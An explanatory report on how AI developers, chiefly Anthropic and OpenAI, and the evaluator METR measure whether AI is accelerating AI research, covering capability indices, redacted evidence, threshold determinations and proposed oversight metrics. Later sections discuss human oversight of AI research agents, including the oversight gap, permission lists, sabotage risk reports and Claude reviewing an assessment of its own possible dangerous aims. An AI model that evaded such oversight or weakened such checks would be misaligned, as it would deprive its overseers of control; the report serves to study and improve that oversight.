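OpenAI and Anthropic decide which records to release, when to release them, and what period they cover. Both sell coding agents, so they have a commercial reason to publish impressive figures about those agents. They also have reasons to withhold details of how they speed up research, which could help competitors. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. For now it publishes voluntarily, and in November it gave no date for its next update.

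Anthropic let METR examine internal evidence about how far AI was accelerating its research, but kept the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and indicate where they depended on redacted material, but it added that much of that material had several plausible interpretations.

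The records developers have published make it hard to evaluate larger claims of uplift. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, mentions informal reports by Anthropic staff of a roughly twelvefold uplift from the company's internal models, three times the figure from the company's March poll. The increase could be due to better models, a different question, or a different group of respondents, and none of the published counts of code, hours or completed tasks show which explanation is right.

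## Can the acceleration of AI progress itself be measured?

An acceleration test checks whether new AI models improve on old ones faster than they used to. Counts of code, agent hours and experiments don't measure this, because they describe the inputs to AI research rather than its results. The test needs a score that stays meaningful for years, and no single benchmark lasts that long. SWE-bench went from almost no successes to saturation in two years, so it could not have shown a speed-up in the third year.

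Researchers combine many benchmarks into a capability index, which gives each model one overall score, and measure how fast the scores rise. METR applied this method to Anthropic's models in autumn 2026 and estimated that they were improving about twice as fast as before. METR was much less sure how much of the speed-up came from AI.

### How a capability index works

The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who took different exams. The method places models and benchmarks on the same scale. Each model has a capability, *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is:

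1 / (1 + e^(−*a* × (*C* − *D*)))

Here *a* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1. A model with a capability of 130 should score 27%, one at 140 should score 50%, and one at 150 should score 73%. At 180 the expected score is 98%, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish between strong models, and harder benchmarks are needed.

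A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses together, adjusting them until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. The models don't all have to take the same benchmarks. If an old model took benchmarks A and B, and a new one took B and C, their results on B show how A and C compare in difficulty. This lets the index span several years even though most of its benchmarks were useful for only part of that time.

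Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It calls a score on its own "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert scores into expected results on each benchmark. The scores have error bars because many models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer way of fitting the index that gives better-justified estimates of this uncertainty.

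Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's software to make its own index, AECI. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. The internal benchmarks help because Anthropic can run them on models it hasn't released. But few models have been run on both the public and the internal benchmarks, so the two sets are only weakly linked, and AECI scores aren't directly comparable with scores on Epoch AI's index.

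### From scores to acceleration

To estimate acceleration, an analyst plots the scores against the models' dates, chooses a date at which the trend may have changed, and fits a straight line to the scores on each side of it. The acceleration is the later slope divided by the earlier one.

Suppose a company's best score rises by 18 points in 18 months, or 12 points a year, and then by 24 points in the following year. The slope ratio is 24/12, so progress is twice as fast. If the newest model had scored three points lower, the gain would be 21 points and the ratio 1.75. If the company had tested its early models badly and they had actually been gaining 15 points a year, the ratio would be 1.6. Small errors in the early or late scores can therefore change whether the ratio crosses a threshold.

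Anthropic saw a steeper slope when it released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but it did not conclude that AI was speeding up its research by that much. In the model's system card, it credited the advances it could identify to human research, because the people responsible said the models available at the time had given them little help. This was consistent with its estimate that a fourfold uplift would have less than a twofold effect on progress.

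This reading was reasonable at the time, because most of the research behind Mythos Preview would have used older, weaker models. But Anthropic did not describe the advances, so outsiders could not check its account of who or what had produced them.

The estimates then rose through the year. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 in a later card for a Haiku model (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

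### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews.

METR also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff numbers, records of AI use, and the computing power used for each kind of training. Anthropic shared its analyses of how much AI was speeding up research, along with forecasts for a future model. METR called this access unprecedented, but Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

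METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Analysis | Current rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, from Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range under other choices of method | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

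Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as it had in the previous two. METR limits the overall judgement to well-specified tasks.

The 1.4 is the most awkward result, and METR offers two explanations for why it is lower than the main estimate. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how quickly its models were improving, which would make the earlier slope too shallow and the 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the models' scores a poorer guide to its progress. The two explanations imply opposite things about how much weight to give the 1.9, and the scores alone don't show which is right.

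The range of 1.1 to 2.9 deserves as much attention as the 95% interval because it shows how the estimate varies when analysts make different reasonable choices. The interval covers only random error within one analysis of the data. An estimate near 1.1 means there was hardly any acceleration.

METR disclosed several facts that bear on its independence. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, which it used mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access to companies. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

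According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

A slope ratio doesn't show why progress sped up. A company's models could improve faster because the company bought more chips, hired more researchers, found a better training method, or gave its staff better AI agents.

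METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It could examine this directly because Anthropic had shared figures for the compute used in training. If compute triples every year, it adds roughly the same number of points to the index each year, so the line stays straight. The slope increases only if compute starts to grow by a larger factor each year or if something else improves faster.

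*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) reworks METR's graph in several versions and gives the current trend as about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If chips and better algorithms contribute equally to progress in an ordinary year, as Anthropic assumes, and chips contribute no more now than they did then, algorithms must be improving nearly three times as fast as before.

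METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If 80% of the extra 14 points a year come from AI, Anthropic would be gaining about 18 points a year without it. AI would then be making progress about 1.6 times as fast as it otherwise would (29/18), although progress is 1.9 times as fast as it used to be. The difference matters for a threshold such as Anthropic's, which compares the current rate with both the past rate and the rate without AI's contribution.

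METR reached the 80% without an experiment, by ruling out one major alternative, looking at how staff used AI, and asking researchers what they thought was responsible. The researchers did not all agree. Of the eleven quoted in METR's report, two named hiring as the main cause or close to it, by dprkay's count. Another preferred an explanation that the report gives only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

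METR is more doubtful about AI's role in late 2025, when the faster trend began, and thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration then. This is plausible, because by Anthropic's own measure Claude was still leading less than 1% of the company's AI research in February 2026. AI could have helped in 2025 without leading any research, but it seems unlikely to have caused most of a doubling. A change in training methods may have started the acceleration, and AI assistance may then have kept it going. A single straight line after October 2025 would not show that change of cause.

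AI systems are not producing even the current acceleration on their own. METR understands that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. But Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions could come soon.

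### What outsiders can check

METR's graph shows scores for several unreleased models under labels such as "Model 2", so anyone can fit their own lines to the points. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out the idea that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise kept its old pace, which someone could still argue from the public models alone.

dprkay tried a compromise, allowing for a jump at Mythos Preview as well as a change of slope. The slope ratio then falls to 1.63, or to 1.69 if the new slope starts ten weeks later, to give researchers time to make use of the model. dprkay suspects that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. The distinction matters because a company can get a jump by training an unusually large model once, while a steeper slope means that each later model also arrives sooner.

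Checking the cause is much harder, because METR could not describe some of the evidence it saw, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The report also gives no separate acceleration figures for the different stages of training. Outsiders can therefore dispute the 1.9 figure, but they can do little to check the 80% figure beyond deciding whether to trust METR.

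The same applies to METR's finding that nothing obvious would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The finding is directly relevant to the dispute about whether a shortage of compute would stop a software explosion, but its details are redacted, so readers can't use it to settle the dispute.

Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that says it will soon reach a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of progress, and contrasts them with the data OpenAI has published. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thinks the report was worth having despite them, and suggests that the US Congress subpoena the redacted material. Anthropic says the information could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason for the redactions if faster progress is the danger, but it does not explain why a regulator, or a second group of assessors bound by the same confidentiality,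 could not see the evidence.

### Was Anthropic only catching up?

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running thread of short posts, offered an alternative explanation after METR's report came out. In the public Epoch Capabilities Index, the leading scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. That was when reasoning models appeared, which developers train with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. But the speed-up was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025.

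According to nostalgebraist, if coding agents had caused a new acceleration on top of the first, the industry's best models should by now be improving at about four times the original rate. Instead, each company's rate of improvement has doubled once, at a different time. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning about a year later. Few people credited AI assistance for OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, when agents were too weak to help much, so it is odd to credit AI assistance for a very similar speed-up at Anthropic.

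This explanation fits several of METR's own findings, including the lower ratio when METR included all developers and the doubts about late 2025. METR's evidence on compute counts against it to some extent, because a company that scales up reinforcement learning usually uses more compute for it, and METR saw the figures for each kind of training. But Anthropic could also have learned to do reinforcement learning better without using more compute. METR's remaining argument is that AI's share of the work has grown enormously since the trend changed. If that growth is speeding up research, the slope should keep getting steeper, whereas a company that had only caught up would settle at its new pace.

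Revenue has a similar problem as a measure of progress, because the combined growth rate of several companies can rise even if none of them speeds up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined rate would have risen anyway as Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

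### Problems with slopes

A capability index has no natural unit, so apparent acceleration can be an artifact of the scale. Multiplying every score by ten would leave the slope ratio unchanged, but stretching only one part of the scale would change it. Suppose a company gains 15 points in one year, from 125 to 140, and 30 points in the next, from 140 to 170. If a point above 140 represents half as much real improvement as a point below it, the company made the same progress in both years. The spacing of the scores depends on the statistical model and the choice of benchmarks, so no one can rule this out from the index alone.

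METR's baseline is also short, at about 19 months, and one company releases a limited number of models in that time. METR notes that the true acceleration could be lower if the historical rate was unusually slow. A longer baseline would reduce the noise but would include older models that took fewer of the same tests.

**Benchmarks mostly contain well-specified tasks**, and METR says the acceleration might be limited to work that a computer or a language model can grade. Agents have improved fastest on this kind of work, so the index could start rising twice as fast while models improved much more slowly at choosing research questions or running long, messy projects. METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes the newest scores, the ones that matter most, less reliable.

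Developers can also train for the tests, even without using the test questions. If a company buys a thousand practice tasks that resemble its coding benchmarks, its scores may rise faster than its models' general ability. Test designers also make new benchmarks in response to what current models can do, and dprkay wonders whether this tends to produce straight lines on an index regardless of the underlying progress.

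Finally, a change in the rate of progress takes time to detect. If progress doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, a model released two months after the change will be only 2.5 points above the old trend, which could easily be noise. After a year the gap will be 15 points, but by then a year of faster progress will already have happened. Epoch AI adds that its method for detecting accelerations assumes the trend changed on a single date, while a real acceleration might build up gradually. In that case, the average slope since the chosen date would understate the current speed.

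### Computing efficiency as a second measure

An alternative is to track algorithmic efficiency, which rises as a developer needs less compute to reach a given result. Unlike an index point, a threefold gain in efficiency has a clear meaning, and the measure separates the effect of better methods from the effect of more chips. If efficiency had been tripling every year and then rose ninefold in one year, the pace of algorithmic progress would have doubled.

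The main difficulty is choosing a standard for measuring progress. Many researchers use pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model that has finished the first stage of training predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* instead estimates algorithmic progress from a capability index, so its estimates have the same problems as the index.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same private sample from its codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The factor is between four and ten, depending on the fitting method.

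This is a much bigger change than METR found at Anthropic, but loss doesn't measure efficiency alone, because it also falls when a developer trains a larger model with more chips. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. To confirm that for OpenAI, an outsider would need to know how much compute went into each of the 13 models.

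The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that publicly known events explain most of the break. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of accumulated human ideas and used chips it had previously been unable to use well, its loss would fall steeply without any help from AI. This is a strong objection to reading the sevenfold figure as an acceleration in research. If gw is right, the steep decline should end once OpenAI has used up this backlog.

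Loss also misses the second stage of training. In his response to OpenAI, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. The figures that oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) takes from his article show how far the two measures can diverge:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
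| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Loss barely changed between GPT-4o and o3, but the index rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. Someone who tracked only loss would have missed the largest change in the index in 2024, which came with the arrival of reasoning models.

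Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss shows a break that appears in neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's. In a research note on 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens to work through a problem. Progress in that skill raises benchmark scores without lowering loss, so a company that alternates between improving pretraining and improving reasoning could show an acceleration on one measure and a steady trend on the other. The researchers present this as a possible explanation, and such notes get less review than METR's reports.

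Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. The change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. Each company measures loss on its own data, so only the slopes are comparable. Even on a shared test set, a lower loss would not show whether a person or an agent had the idea behind it, and neither does a higher index score.

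## Has any developer crossed its own threshold, and how was that decided?

Anthropic said on 10 November 2026, in a filing for its planned stock-market listing, that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Over the preceding year, it had concluded that one model after another did not meet the threshold, while both its definition of the threshold and the evidence it relied on kept changing.

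| Date | What Anthropic assessed | Conclusion | Main evidence or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Could not replace an entry-level researcher | Staff survey |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, but harder to rule out | Staff survey and follow-up questions |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Had not doubled the pace of progress | Daily experience of using the model |
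| August 2026 | Its models up to 15 July | Research significantly faster, but by less than a factor of two | Leading indicators |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Low risk | Well below human researchers, and on trend |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold | Not close to replacing the research staff |
| 10 November 2026 | The company's progress as a whole | Threshold met | Expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

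### From Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview

Anthropic assessed Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 against its old threshold, which a model reached if it could fully automate an entry-level researcher's job. On 10 February 2026, it announced that it had judged Opus 4.6 not to have crossed the threshold, but added that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult". The same day, it published a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, which covered much of what it would have had to address if the model had crossed.

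In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued more broadly that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed the argument and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Besides the faults in the staff survey, METR found that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before it could do all of it.

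METR still agreed that the risk was very low, citing evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic therefore seems to have reached the right answer without publishing a good argument for it. The gap mattered nine months later, when Anthropic met its threshold through faster progress, without a model close to replacing its researchers. Its February argument had left out that possibility.

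The acceleration test was in force by April, when Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview. The company concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It relied mainly on its staff's daily experience with the model, which is good evidence about substitution because people who work with a model all day learn which jobs they still can't give it. That experience is much weaker evidence about acceleration, because a researcher can't tell from daily work whether the company's next three models will arrive sooner than they would have without Mythos Preview.

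### The August report and its private version

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report covered the period up to 15 July and disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that the company had no plans to release. Version 3.4 of the policy, which set the threshold's definition, had taken effect on 8 July, only a week before that period ended.

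According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the main finding was that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would have been without AI. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) finds noticeably less conviction behind that rating than before, and notes that the company's best task-based tests had saturated. Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed its models had become a key reason the faster pace continued.

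METR also read a private version of the report, which Brinsa (2026) compares with the public one in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

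Both descriptions are accurate, but they give readers very different impressions. On an index that used to rise by 15 points a year, an acceleration of 1.97 would mean about 29.5 points a year, and a doubling would mean 30. Nobody can measure progress precisely enough to tell those apart. When METR later estimated the acceleration from Anthropic's capability index, its 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic wrote only that the factor was below two, so readers couldn't tell that its estimate was just under two.

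In its review of 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible, though not its best guess, that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it by July. The review appeared 113 days after the date it concerned. If the pace of progress really had doubled, Anthropic would have made more than seven months of ordinary progress by then.

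Anthropic continued to assess its models one at a time between the August report and METR's review. In September, it again rated the risk from automated research as low, this time for Mythos 5.1, because the model was still well below the ability of Anthropic's researchers and engineers and its effect on the pace of research was in line with current trends. The comparison with staff bears directly on whether the model could replace them, but the comparison with trends is less reassuring because the trend itself was in doubt. If progress is already running at 1.97 times its old rate, a model that only keeps up with the trend could take the company past its threshold.

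### The filings of November 2026

A company selling shares to the public must tell investors about the risks. In its original prospectus, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Zinner reports that in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which followed on 2 November, the company admitted that it had missed such an acceleration in the past and warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy.

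Three days later METR published its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR thought AI was the main reason progress was still that fast. The next day Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence, compared these findings with Anthropic's policy and argued that the company had already crossed its threshold.

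This argument does not establish that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. The new rate must also be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and METR's central estimates imply that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.6. But those estimates are too rough to rule out a crossing. A threefold acceleration would not have surprised METR, and if AI accounted for 80% of that increase, AI would have been speeding up progress by a factor of 2.1.

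Cotra's larger concern was what a doubling would imply about the researchers. She reasoned as follows:

- Part of AI progress comes from more chips, so for AI to double the total, better methods have to arrive about two to three times as fast.
- Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four- to ninefold.
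- Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining it takes more and more labour. Cotra therefore puts the uplift now needed at about tenfold.

Cotra means that every researcher would work ten times as fast, not that the company would have ten times as many researchers. She thinks that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

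The twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff report is weak support for Cotra's tenfold figure, though she points out that the two are close. Brinsa explains that the twelvefold figure came from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and that METR treated it as very loose evidence. The tenfold figure also depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. In April, Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take about a fortyfold uplift, and twelvefold would fall well short of that.

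In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR (2026) had reached a compatible view in September after examining an early version. It thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but considered it a substantial step up from Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Much of METR's evidence for the improvement came from a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

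On 10 November Anthropic amended its prospectus again, now saying it had determined that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace of progress and how capable it expected its future models to be, not on results from its current models. It also deleted a sentence stating that it had not designated any of its current models as exceeding the threshold.

### How the company could cross without the model

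The statements of 9 and 10 November are compatible because the acceleration test applies to a series of models, and Anthropic can meet it by expecting a doubling it has not yet observed. Suppose ordinary progress is 15 points a year and Anthropic's models up to Mythos 5.2 have been gaining 28, an observed acceleration of about 1.9. If results from models still in development lead the company to expect 33 points over the next year, the expected acceleration is 2.2. The company has met this part of the test, even though no released model has shown a doubling.

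Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects to the decision on the model and complains that readers are being "gaslit", since METR had estimated an acceleration of about 1.9 only days before. He thinks such decisions ultimately rest on "vibes", although he considers most of them good. Anthropic can defend its answer about Mythos 5.2 under the policy's wording, but Mowshowitz has a point about the effect on readers. Someone who relied on the system card would have believed that Anthropic was still short of its threshold, a day before the company told investors that it had met it.

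Anthropic has also not explained how confident a forecast must be to count under the policy's word "expect", or how far ahead it may extend. Developers nearly always expect their next models to be better, and after a year of faster progress, many would expect the pace to keep rising. The policy's wording could cover both a forecast that progress will double next month and a forecast that it will double in two years, although the first calls for more urgent action.

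### What changed once Anthropic had crossed

Anthropic made few new commitments in the filing. It wrote that it was still assessing the data and evaluating the implications, and that more reports would follow. On 12 November, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. When the company updated that page on 2 December, it did not change the threshold's definition.

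Under the policy, meeting the threshold called for the measures described earlier, such as central logs of AI development and more ambitious security research, but did not by itself require Anthropic to stop training or withdraw a model. Anthropic had begun some of this work before the determination. In April, it reported that it had launched the "moonshot" research projects planned in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It also clarified that it could still pause development when the policy did not require it to.

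Anthropic warned investors that as Claude does more of the company's work, people may lose sight of some processes, to the point where no individual or group can easily understand and control them. The central logs address this danger. Whether they help will depend on how far people can trust the AI systems that search them.

OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August after a possible but unconfirmed crossing of the Critical level for cyber security. This was a more visible change than anything Anthropic announced in its filing. However, OpenAI could restrict one model that might do harm, whereas Anthropic had determined that its whole research process was getting faster, and restricting one model would not necessarily slow that process down.

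### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if it helps each researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would. In August 2025, OpenAI judged that GPT-5 fell short of this level. The model could solve only about 2% of the research problems that had delayed OpenAI's own projects.

The case for High has become much stronger since then. OpenAI says it has built an automated research intern. Its staff's statements about what they would give up to keep their coding agents suggest that the agents make each person up to about 1.7 times as productive. But when working without help, OpenAI's agents still failed to finish more than half of the tasks lasting two to four hours, and a research group would expect better from a good mid-career engineer. OpenAI could reasonably argue that it has or hasn't reached High, because it has never quantified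 the help such an engineer provides.

Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither the company's acceleration level nor its automation level for machine learning research. The company has since released stronger models. The acceleration level has no numerical threshold, so the result depends on how large a speedup the company considers substantial.

Whether a doubling like the one Anthropic expects would cross a threshold depends on the company. It would be far below the fivefold acceleration in OpenAI's Critical level, but once it had happened, it could well meet Google DeepMind's acceleration level if AI had caused it. Anthropic's announcement is therefore not evidence that it is ahead of the other two, since either could have the same acceleration without crossing its own threshold.

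### Who decides, and who can check

Anthropic made every determination about its own models. Its outside reviewer, METR, often depended on Anthropic for evidence. Anthropic cited METR's testing of Mythos 5.1 as consistent with its own conclusion, but METR (2026) based that assessment mainly on information from the company and on background knowledge of earlier models. The company's information included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few of its own tests, with ten working days of access. The two assessments agreed but were not independent, since an error in Anthropic's data could have misled both.

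Anthropic also had some control over what METR published. It could review and edit METR's summary for the Mythos 5.2 system card before METR approved the final text. METR made the underlying observations on 23 September, and the summary appeared 47 days later. In the larger assessment that autumn, METR controlled its methods and conclusions but reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

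Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them partly on commercial grounds. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

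Inside Anthropic, the main check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial interest in the company and can generally elect a majority of its board. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an external review of Anthropic's Risk Reports, and it must approve the company's choice of reviewers. It did not request a review of the August report, though Mowshowitz thinks it should request one next time. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway, as part of its larger assessment. Claude also reviewed the report's chapter on whether Anthropic's models might have dangerous aims, so it was helping to assess a risk that it might itself pose.

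No regulator confirmed the determination of 10 November. The prospectus's front page carries the standard notice that neither the Securities and Exchange Commission nor any other regulatory body has ruled on its accuracy. Even so, investors can sue over false or missing information in a prospectus, which gives a company a strong reason to disclose a risk early, but also a reason to err on the side of warning too much. Similar wording could therefore have come from a safety team that expected to cross the threshold soon or from a lawyer who wanted to leave nothing out.

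## What could replace or supplement a single threshold?

When Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold, outsiders learned that the company expected faster progress, but they learned much less about how well its staff could still understand and control the research. Most proposals for improving on a single threshold try to measure that understanding and control as well, or to limit what companies do without having to determine how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

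### Fourteen metrics and the oversight gap

In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed tracking fourteen metrics together, because each is a poor guide on its own. Five come from experiments on models, two from staff surveys, three from monitoring everyday work, and four from a company's records of its staff, computing power, spending and rules.

Several of the metrics are meant to track the "oversight gap", which is the oversight that AI research needs minus the oversight that people achieve. Oversight here means both understanding the work and using that understanding to control it. Automation can increase the oversight needed, because agents produce more code and experiments to check, and because each decision matters more if progress is faster. It can also reduce the oversight achieved, because researchers who no longer do the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge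 they need to spot mistakes. But automation can also narrow the gap if agents make fewer errors than people or help to find errors.

Suppose a team spends five hours a week reviewing 100 code changes, or three minutes on each. Agents then raise the number of changes to 1,000, and the team triples its reviewing time to 15 hours, which leaves 54 seconds for each change. Unless the agents' changes need much less checking, the gap between the review they need and the review they get has widened, though someone who looked only at the hours would think oversight had improved.

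Chan, Padarath and colleagues try to track changes in the gap, which has no natural unit, rather than its absolute size. Their most direct metric uses a random sample of agents' work. The company records how people reviewed each piece and counts the defects that turn up, including those found only after the work went into use. If people review as carefully as before and defects become more common, the work needs more oversight than it used to. This is fairly practical for code, but researchers can disagree about what counts as a defect in an analysis, and may not notice one for years.

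### Four of the metrics in detail

The capital share of research spending is the easiest of the fourteen to calculate. It is the cost of computing power for research divided by all research spending, including salaries. A company that spends $1 billion on research staff, $3 billion on computing power and nothing else has a capital share of 75%. The share should rise as AI takes over people's work, but it would also rise if the company paid for one very large training run, and it would fall to 60% if chips became half as expensive. A breakdown of how the company uses its computing power would help, because a large increase in the amount used to run agents inside the company would be better evidence of automation than a rise in the total.

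To measure how researchers spend their time, a company could use software that classifies what is on their screens. The categories would include writing code, designing experiments, instructing agents and checking what agents produce. Unlike a survey about uplift, this doesn't require anyone to imagine working without AI. A large shift from writing code to directing and checking agents would be strong evidence of automation. But the software can't detect whether someone with a file open is reading it carefully, and it doesn't record thinking done away from the computer. Staff may also dislike being watched this closely.

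If a manager takes two minutes to accept an agent's advice on next month's training run, time records would miss the agent's influence. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest a short survey whenever a company makes a high-stakes decision, such as launching a large training run, dividing computing power between teams or releasing a model. The people responsible would report whether AI proposed the options, analysed the data or made a recommendation that they adopted largely unchanged, and how they checked its work. This would provide information missing from OpenAI's published records, which measure planning only in tokens. However, people might understate their reliance on AI to protect their reputations, and the survey wouldn't show whether the decisions were good.

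A permission list sets out what agents may do and whose approval they need. It might allow agents to start small experiments but require a person's approval before they change production code or start a major training run. Because the list describes company rules, nobody has to estimate a model's ability, and an outsider could see when the company removed an approval requirement. The main weakness is that practice can differ from the rules when managers grant exceptions or approve requests without reading them. Looser permissions may also be harmless if the agents have become much more reliable.

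Chan, Padarath and colleagues rated how feasible each metric was and how sensitive the information would be:

| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity | What companies still had to do in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share | High | Moderate | Calculate and report it |
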